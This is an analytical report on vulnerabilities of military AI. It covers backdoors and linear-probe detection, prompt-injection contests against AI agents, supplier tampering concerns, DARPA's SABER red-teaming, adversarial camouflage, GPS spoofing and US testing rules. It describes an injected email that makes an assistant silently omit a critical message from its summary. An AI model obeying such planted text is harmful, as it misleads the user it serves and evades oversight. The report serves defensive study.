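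Monitoring a model while it runs is another option. Researchers in the programme trained simple detectors, called linear probes, to recognise when a backdoor was active inside a language model. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. However, the researchers trained the probes on examples that contained the trigger, which a defender normally does not know.

Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. Retraining or pruning a model can weaken the backdoor, but defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains. An armed force that finds a backdoor would therefore do better to return to an earlier version it trusts, if it has one, than to repair the model.

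#### Files and insiders

TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated backdoor attacks among the models they examined from public collections. This is only modestly reassuring, because the detectors can miss backdoors and the collections do not include military models.

Cruder tampering has already happened. Attackers have uploaded model files that contain malicious code, and an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance reportedly sabotaged the training of a model. Insiders have an advantage over outsiders because they already have permission to change the data or code.

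A digital signature protects a model after its developers have approved it. The developers sign the file with a secret key, and the aircraft rejects any file whose contents no longer match the signature. This stops someone at a depot from replacing the model or changing a few of its parameters. It does not protect against a backdoor added before approval, and an insider who controls the key can sign an altered model. Requiring two people from separate teams to approve each version would make the insider attack harder.

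### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection doesn't require altering the language model. The attacker only has to write text that the model will process, for instance on a website that analysts search.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on a month-long public contest in spring 2025 to make AI agents break their rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid their attack in material the agent read, compared with 5.7% when they typed it directly to the agent.

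The gap between direct and hidden attacks was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% versus 36.8%. This is worrying for military use because intelligence work is largely reading what other people wrote.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which attackers also had to keep the user from noticing. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user received a normal-looking summary without the most important item. The same trick in an intelligence summary would cause an omission error that the analyst could not detect from the summary.

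Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text. A real attacker would usually know less but could try more often. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63%.

Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time, but attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*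 (2026).

| Test of hidden instructions | What the percentage counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Sessions in which an agent broke a rule | 27.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Attempts that caused harm and met the scenario's conditions, usually concealment | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| OpenAI, as reported by TechRepublic | Average success against GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
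| Gray Swan, as reported by The Decoder | Success against Opus 5 within 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The rows measure different things, so they cannot show how fast models have improved or which is safest. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is better evidence of progress because both figures come from the same test, but results on the same test can still depend on the choice of attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against simple comparisons between models in its Gray Swan test because the automated attacker had trained against Claude models.

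No successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and that limit applies only to attacks like those tested. Willison (2026), a software developer, similarly argues that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a cleverer attacker would fail. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using these models where an injection could cause irreversible damage. That advice would apply to weapons release, which cannot be undone.

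Isolation limits the harm an attack can do, even if the model fails to recognise it. The part of the system that reads untrusted text cannot act, and a fixed rule determines what information may reach the part that can act. Microsoft's FIDES, for example, controls the flow of information to block hidden instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Dziemian and colleagues also call for isolation, because one attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against nine models.

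Isolation works well against unauthorised actions, such as an agent changing a target list in response to a planted message, but it does less to protect summaries. A captured document has to influence the model's summary of it, so a fixed rule cannot easily separate proper influence from improper. Links to the original documents would let an analyst check what the summary includes, and a separate list of everything the model read would help reveal what the summary left out.

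### The software around the model

Someone who controls the software around a model can change its inputs or outputs without altering the model itself. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In another test, an intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red.

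Those tests predate most military AI. In 2021, the GAO found that some weapon contracts omitted cybersecurity requirements. More recently, an internal Army memo called the security of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) "very high risk", according to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). NGC2 is a prototype battlefield network from Anduril, Palantir and other companies.

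The memo, dated 5 September 2025, warned of "the likelihood of an adversary gaining persistent undetectable access", according to The Sunday Guardian. Its main findings, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, were that any authorised user could see all the data, the system kept no log of what users did, and several outside applications had serious flaws.

The Army replied that it had dealt with the risks, as Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, although one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

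Security reviews are meant to find such flaws in prototypes, so the memo is not evidence that soldiers would have used the system in combat with the flaws still in place. But the public evidence that they were fixed consists mainly of statements by the Army and the companies. The missing log would have been especially serious in a system that recommends targets. After a wrong strike, investigators would have had no record of whether someone had altered a coordinate, and could have mistaken tampering for an ordinary error.

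Limiting each user to the data needed for the job reduces what an insider or someone with a stolen password can reach. A component list names every piece of software in a system, so when someone discovers a flaw in a common component, the Army can quickly find every system that contains it. The list doesn't reveal undiscovered flaws, and it is useful only if someone installs the repairs.

Repairs also became more urgent as AI got much better at hacking in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks in the version for general use.

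### The supplier as a possible tamperer

The company that builds a model has more opportunity to alter it than almost anyone else. In 2026 this became the subject of an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had objected to the use of its Claude models for autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's services. The Pentagon formally told the company on 5 March that it was a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic sued, and its $200 million Pentagon contract collapsed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

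The Pentagon said in a court filing that Anthropic might "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations if it believed someone was crossing its "red lines". Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes the filing, in which the Pentagon also called AI systems "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". In the quoted passage, the Pentagon does not accuse Anthropic of having disabled or altered its technology in this way.

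Anthropic replied in April, in a 96-page filing to a federal appeals court, that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, Newsday reported. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. A federal judge had ruled against the supply-chain label, but the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a senior Pentagon official insisted it still applied.

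The two sides were partly talking about different points in time. If Anthropic's account of the classified networks is right, the company could not switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, but that does not rule out a change made before delivery or in a later update. Testing before deployment would probably reveal a model that openly refused certain tasks, but TrojAI's results give little reason to expect it to reveal a well-hidden backdoor. Anthropic researchers worked on both poisoning studies, which show how such a backdoor could get into a model.

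Any company that trains a model could do the same, which is a reason to check every supplier. The Pentagon singled out Anthropic on the grounds that it had a motive, since it had publicly opposed some uses of its product. But a company that states its objections openly gives the buyer a warning that a secret saboteur would not. An outright refusal to supply a model is also much easier to plan for than a model that fails without explanation.

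If Anthropic cannot access a deployed model to disable it, it also cannot repair a newly discovered weakness. The Pentagon would have to bring in, test and install each update, and any delay would leave the weakness in place longer. Keeping a signed copy of the previous version would at least let operators go back to it if an update caused problems.

A second model from another company would give some protection against a dishonest supplier, because both companies would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger to make the models fail together. It would give less protection against poisoned web text, which both models may have learned from. It might also do little against prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues found that between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models they tried.

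## Evidence from wars and field exercises

DARPA launched the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in March 2025 to attack the US military's own AI, because nobody knew how vulnerable it was in the field. Researchers had shown that poisoned data and adversarial patches could work, but the programme's web page, *SABER*, says such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) warns that such results may not carry over to real operations.

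Many stories from recent wars describe armies deceiving each other's AI. Most of them document the deception well but give little evidence that the AI failed.

### How SABER tests a vehicle and a drone

A red team attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) presented prospective bidders with the hypothesis that a red team combining physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks should assess battlefield AI better than a team without those techniques. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the SABER programme, lists eight places to attack, including the surroundings a sensor observes, the database, the model and the data the model receives in use. He said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too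 much on the model alone.

Different kinds of attack can reinforce each other. SABER's drone uses AI to finish its mission when jamming cuts it off from its operator. A red team can jam the link to leave the AI in control of the drone, then feed the AI false sensor data.

The programme has two exercises. In one, an autonomous ground vehicle crosses rough terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. In the other, a small helicopter-type drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions and the red team tries to make them fail. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder identifies the vehicle as RACER, DARPA's off-road driving project, and the agency does not correct this in its answer.

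Some of the rules make the exercises more realistic than most laboratory work. The red team has to gain access to the system as well as design the attack, and deal with several sensors at once. DARPA also planned to vary how much the team knows about the system, from white-box access to a level it calls "hidden-box".

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week. DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness, *R*, as

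*R* = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*).

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, measured on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the aim is to raise *R* by 40% by the fourth experiment.

The score can rise without the attack doing more damage. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so *P* is 0.5, while *T* and *C* are both 0.8. *R* is then 1.43. If the team learns to produce the same attack in half the time at half the cost, *R* rises 62% to 2.31, although the vehicle goes no slower. Some of the improvement could also come from practice on the same vehicle, because the schedule compares the team with its own earlier results, not with a separate team that lacks the new tools.

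SABER excludes ordinary jamming and hacking unless they affect the AI. This limits the measurement to the AI's vulnerabilities, but commanders will not be able to use the results to judge whether attacking a drone's AI is easier than jamming the drone.

DARPA planned to start in November 2025, but the known contracts date from 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). A Lockheed Martin contract from the same month is worth up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA's plan allows four months for preparation, so if work began in February, the vehicle exercise would run until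 about March 2027 and the drone exercise would follow.

No results from SABER were public by early December 2026. Their absence is weak evidence of how the red team is doing, because participants need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

DARPA had already watched live opponents defeat an AI in an earlier project, Squad X, which was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the military analyst Paul Scharre. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot without being detected.

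All eight succeeded. Phil Root, the DARPA official who described the test to Scharre, said that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling the whole time, and one walked behind a fir tree he was carrying.

The failure clearly lay with the AI. Nobody had interfered with the sensor, and a human sentry would probably have noticed people giggling under a box. The system had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed Marines who moved in other ways. They fooled it without an optimised pattern or knowledge of the model's inner workings, although six days in front of it may have given them some idea of which cues it relied on.

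Root is a named official, which makes the account better evidence than most battlefield stories. But the published version omits the system's detection rate for Marines who walked normally that day. Even if all eight attempts were independent (those made in pairs were not), the result is compatible with a system that detects such tricks up to 31% of the time. Scharre cautioned that the test did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and a detector trained on more varied movement would probably do better now. It could still fail against a trick its developers had not thought of.

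DARPA's 2025 statement is still defensible, because it covered techniques that researchers had developed in laboratories, and a game against friendly Marines isn't a military operation. But readers could easily mistake the statement for evidence that battlefield AI is hard to fool.

### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers at Engels-2 air base. DroneXL (2024) reported that by October 2024 some Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, in the Arctic, had up to 20 tyres on each wing. The purpose of the tyres is inferred, and there is more than one possible explanation. Tyrepress' *Russian air force relying on tyres for anti-drone protection* (2023) reports suggestions that the rubber might absorb a small drone's impact or shield the fuel tanks from fragments.

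The other explanation is that the tyres confuse missiles that find their target by comparing an infrared image with stored pictures. Ukraine had such missiles, including the British-made Storm Shadow. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirming this explanation.

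In the transcript in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore was explaining why users should be able to retrain AI models themselves. She gave a "classic unclassified example", in which someone puts tyres on a plane's wings and "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She doesn't mention Russia or any missile that missed in that passage. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some models, but weaker evidence of what Russia intended. Matching an image to a stored picture also doesn't require a neural network, so even if the tyres had fooled a missile, that might not count as deceiving AI.

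Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web provides only limited evidence on whether tyres placed on aircraft stop AI from recognising them. On 1 June 2025, drones smuggled into Russia in trucks attacked several air bases. *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that footage released by Ukraine's security service shows drones closing in on aircraft with tyres on their wings. But *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (Chatham House, 2025) reports that people operated the drones remotely, and a pilot watching a video feed can recognise a bomber under tyres. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says Ukraine had also used old bombers in a museum to train AI for the attack. If the AI did steer some of the drones, the tyres did not stop all of them. However, the security service chose which four minutes of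 footage to release, and it had reason to leave out any drone that failed to recognise its target.

### Zebra stripes on trucks

In late May 2026, photographs began to show Russian military trucks painted in black and white stripes and swirls. The paint appeared as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, RFE/RL reported. The pattern resembles "dazzle" camouflage from the First World War, which made it harder for an enemy to judge a ship's speed and heading.

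The claim that the stripes are aimed at AI comes partly from a military blogger on the Russian side, who described them as an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Outside experts reached the same conclusion from the photographs. The purpose of the stripes is therefore more certain than that of the tyres, although a blogger's caption is weaker evidence than an order from the Russian army would be.

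Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, explained in UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes make a truck look unlike anything in the classifier's training images. The results with random patterns in the digital tests on cars suggest that a pattern does not have to be optimised to have this effect. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because the other side can retrain its classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks.

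How long the paint keeps working therefore depends on how quickly the other side retrains its model. Moore warned that if an update takes six months, the enemy can put something other than tyres on the wings the next day and break the model again. Central Command planned to have five groups of users try adapting image-recognition models without help from engineers in October 2024. Faster retraining also creates a risk, because an enemy who knows that the model is trained on last week's images can stage scenes for it to learn from. SABER's list of eight attacks includes changing the surroundings to poison training data.

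No public evidence shows that the stripes have saved a truck. People still fly the drones on this battlefield remotely, according to UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that AI helps recognise and follow targets but does not usually find, select and attack one by itself. The stripes may protect a truck from a drone's software, but they also make it easier for the pilot to spot than a green truck.

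### Decoys that fool people too

In January 2026 a Russian BM-35 drone hit what Moscow claimed was a Ukrainian F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield. Open-source analysts concluded that the aircraft was a full-scale dummy, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video*. Trench Art (2026) pointed out that the drone's own video showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape.

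The strike on a dummy is well documented, but there is no sign that the drone's AI chose the target. Someone presumably sent the drone to that airfield, about 200 km behind the front, before its camera could see the aircraft. If so, the people who planned the mission made the first mistake, and anyone watching the video missed a chance to correct it. Forces News' *The art of deception* describes a Russian video of a drone homing in on a Ukrainian rocket launcher that turned out to be inflatable, and the same reasoning applies there. Armies used decoys in the First World War, long before AI existed.

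American officers disagree about how good a decoy has to be. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would fool nobody, because modern algorithms also analyze an aircraft's signature and pattern of activity. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues instead for "good enough" decoys, partly because even advanced opponents have limited processing power. The fake F-16 supports the second view for a single drone with a camera, but provides no evidence on Allvin's harder case, in which an enemy combines satellites, radar and radio intercepts over several weeks.

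### False positions and the captured RQ-170

Satellite-navigation spoofing has a much better field record than attacks on AI. A receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of one millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 m. They are very faint when they reach the ground, so a spoofer can send stronger imitations with false timing, which make the receiver calculate a wrong position. Civilian signals are fairly easy to imitate because their format is published. Encryption makes military signals much harder to fake.

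In June 2017, GPS receivers on ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport on land. The false positions are well documented, but who sent the signals has only been inferred. The crews could tell that the positions were wrong because they could see they were at sea. An uncrewed aircraft and its safety monitor may have no comparable way to check a false position.

The best-known claim that a drone was captured by falsifying its navigation data dates from December 2011, when Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. American officials admitted losing the drone but blamed a malfunction.

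Iran's possession of the aircraft is documented, but its account of the capture is unverified. In June 2012, Humphreys and his colleagues demonstrated the principle in New Mexico by spoofing a small civilian helicopter drone and making it drop towards the ground. That drone used unencrypted civilian signals, whereas the RQ-170 presumably had access to encrypted ones and probably also had inertial navigation, which cannot be spoofed by radio. However, the RQ-170's good condition suggests some kind of controlled descent, which fits Iran's story but would also fit a drone that lost its link and came down on autopilot.

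The attack Iran describes would have deceived a navigation receiver and a programmed autopilot, without requiring a learned model to fail. The case matters for AI because SABER plans to try the same sequence against its own drone, using jamming to cut out the human and then false data to mislead the machine.

### What the public record leaves out

Only one of the cases was clearly a failure of AI, judging by what failed and whether the same trick would have worked on a person. It happened during a test by friendly forces.

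| Case | What is documented | What is claimed or inferred | What failed | Would it have fooled a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines' test | Eight of eight went undetected, by a DARPA official's account | How a newer system would do | The AI | Probably not, at least with the box |
| Tyres on bombers | The tyres, and drones reaching some of the aircraft | That they are meant to confuse image-matching missiles | Nothing, as far as is known | No |
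| Striped trucks | The paint | That it is meant to confuse AI, and that it works | Nothing, as far as is known | No, it makes the truck more visible |
| Fake F-16 | A drone hit a dummy | That the drone's AI was deceived | Probably the people who chose the target | Yes, apparently |
| RQ-170 | Iran had the aircraft | That Iran spoofed its navigation | Unknown | Perhaps not a pilot on board |

Both sides in a war have reasons to mislead. Ukraine said Operation Spider's Web had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counted 11 strategic bombers destroyed, using foreign officials' statements and analyses of imagery. The two figures count different things, but Meduza, in *The impact of ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), also judged the losses far smaller than Ukraine claimed. Claims about AI are much harder to check, because satellite images can show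 burnt-out bombers but not whether a drone's software recognised a truck.

Even honest reports would not show whether stripes work, because they would lack a comparison between striped and plain trucks. An analyst would need to know how many trucks of each kind used the same roads, how many drones had each kind in view, and how many of those drones were relying on AI at the time. If drones hit fewer striped trucks, that could be because units with the time to paint their trucks also drive at night or have better jammers.

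The public record also over-represents decoys relative to camouflage. When a drone hits a dummy, it makes a commission error, and both sides get a video of it. When a drone flies past a striped truck because its software fails to recognise the vehicle, it makes an omission error that may leave no trace. The truck's driver never learns that the paint worked, and the drone's operators see only an empty road or a lost signal. Attacks on vision models are usually meant to cause omission errors of this kind.

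Few attacks on AI have been recorded in war, possibly because they are hard to carry out. In tests, adversarial patches lost much of their effect when the camera's height or angle changed, and in war the enemy may also change the software before a patch can be used. An army that can stop a drone with a jammer also has little reason to spend months designing a patch.

The other possible explanation is that such attacks already work but go unreported. An army that could reliably blind enemy drones would keep the method secret for as long as possible, and an army whose AI had failed would not want to reveal the weakness. If each successful attack had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that none of 10 successful attacks became public, and about an 8% chance that none of 50 did. The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence that there have not been hundreds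 of successful attacks, but poor evidence that there have not been a handful.

The first reading explains more of what can be seen today, because people still steer most of the drones and ordinary deception still works on people. It will become less relevant as jamming pushes armies to let drones finish their attacks without an operator. Ukraine could test the effect of the stripes without waiting for SABER, by running its drones' recognition software on stored footage of striped and plain trucks filmed from the same height. It may have done so already, and would have good reason to keep the results secret.

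## Rules, testing and training: what is required and what audits find

Armed forces keep many test results secret but publish many of their rules. The American rules call for much of what the evidence supports, including tests against an enemy who adapts and training in what a system cannot do. Their main weaknesses are that they do not cover some widely used AI and that outsiders can rarely check whether anyone follows them.

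### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank possible targets first. Designers must build both kinds to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

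US policy does not require a human to approve every attack, as War on the Rocks has pointed out, although many people read it that way. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person can assess the situation, decide to deploy a weapon and then let it operate by itself.

Most of the directive's duties fall on the military services. They must protect weapons from tampering, use AI that can withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing", and test it in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. If they change a weapon after its first operational tests, they must test it again to check that critical safety features still work.

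Several of the directive's requirements bear on over-reliance, though it does not mention automation bias by name. Displays must give operators clear feedback on the system's status. The services must certify that operators have been trained, and the training must cover the system's limits, including those that an enemy's actions may expose. However, the directive sets no pass mark and does not require anyone to measure how often trained operators accept wrong advice, so a service could comply fully without finding out whether its training works.

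Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. An air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles unless a soldier stops it would therefore probably not need this review, even though its crew may have only a minute to spot a mistake. The deputy secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

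It is unclear how much difference the review makes, because outsiders don't know how many weapons the Pentagon has reviewed, changed or rejected. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that as of 2019 no weapon had needed to go through it, either because none met the criteria or because those that did had received waivers. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

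### AI that falls outside the directive

The current directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft or to systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover ARTUµ's flight on the unarmed U-2, although ARTUµ was searching for launchers in a simulated missile strike. It also does not cover the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. Maven is harder to classify because the directive covers a weapon that ranks targets for its operator, but Maven ranks targets for a headquarters that may then choose among many weapons.

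Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version of the 2027 defence bill would try to close this gap by having the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

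A wider definition would have subjected Maven to the directive's tests before the Minab strike. Realistic tests might have revealed that its users had no second source to check the target database against. But a wider definition would give testers far more software to examine, and their main office is shrinking.

### The push for speed

CSIS reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide. Congress may learn of a revision before the public does, because the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change. Basumallik and colleagues trace that requirement to the 2024 defence act.

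The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, had already changed its priorities in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to have the latest commercial models ready for use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). His strategy memo listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

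Directive 3000.09 is not a statute. Federal law separately requires operational tests of major weapon programmes before full production, and the board cannot waive them. But a chatbot or targeting program might not count as a major weapon programme.

Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the standards for developmental testing and helps decide which autonomous weapons may enter formal development. The under secretary also runs the board that can waive those standards. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, who holds the post, has argued that the department has historically deployed too little AI. None of this shows that the board will waive an important test, but the rules provide little protection if it does.

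Thirty days is enough for some tests. To be 95% confident that a model makes a particular error in fewer than 1% of cases, testers need 299 cases in a row without that error. A computer can run the model on that many stored images within hours. Trials with operators take longer, because over-reliance tends to grow as people get used to a system that is usually right. If models change every month, the next model may arrive before the trial ends.

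The strategy's public text contains no specific measure against over-reliance. Under the strategy, the AI office is to judge projects partly by how much people use them, and to base funding mainly on such measures and the projects' effect on missions. Use rises whether people rely on a good system or rely too much on a poor one, so a project leader could improve the usage figure without improving anyone's decisions.

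### What Congress has ordered

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 addresses attacks most directly in section 1513. This section orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and then to apply it to contractors. The Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favour speed, given Hegseth's memo, and urge Congress to check how carefully it weighs the two.

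In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including some from allied countries, issued voluntary guidance advising organisations to record where AI data come from and to use digital signatures to detect changes. Section 1513 could make such measures a condition of a contract, but they would not reveal data that had already been poisoned.

Section 1533 requires a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The Pentagon must use it on every "major" system, defined as one with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a targeting model used by 50 specialists would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The first assessments are not due until January 2028, by which time today's models will probably be obsolete.

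Congress also requires the Pentagon to report each waiver of the autonomous weapons review under Directive 3000.09. Section 1061 gives it 30 days to notify the defence committees and explain the reasons. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would have to report a decision by the Barrier Removal Board to drop some other test.

#### The 2027 bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act goes further, as Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would write the directive's review into law and require systems to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would give investigators a better chance of telling deception from ordinary error. A central repository would collect failures and near misses, which could begin to provide the error rates that accident reports lack.

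Another section of the draft would have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential skills, one of Bainbridge's concerns about automation. In the summer, Liang was uncertain whether the draft would become law, and the House version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

### Britain, the 2023 declaration and the UN talks

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It sets out how defence organisations are to apply the ministry's ethical principles to AI and makes named senior officers responsible for doing so. One principle requires the people involved to understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role, and another requires the system to be reliable, robust and secure.

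Allies describe human control differently. Australia's coalition partners use three different formulations, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. This could cause trouble in a joint operation if one country's staff assume that another's have already checked a target.

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is more explicit about over-reliance than the American directive. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the declaration urges states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, in its capabilities and limitations, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024. It is not legally binding, and its training clause sets no deadline or standard.

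The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have produced similar language. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a May 2025 draft that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The word "detect" is a useful addition because it implies that someone has to measure the bias, but "as much as possible" makes it easy for governments to justify not measuring it.

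### Who does the testing

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon then asked to cut the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds, Liang reports, while the Senate committee proposed making the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies that adapt.

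The services conduct many of the tests themselves, so a smaller office does not necessarily mean fewer tests. The office mainly sets standards, approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results. Independence matters most in this work, because a service that wants a weapon has a reason to interpret the test results generously.

Official tests find problems, such as cybersecurity flaws in weapons and in the Army's NGC2 network. There is much less public evidence that anyone fixed the flaws.

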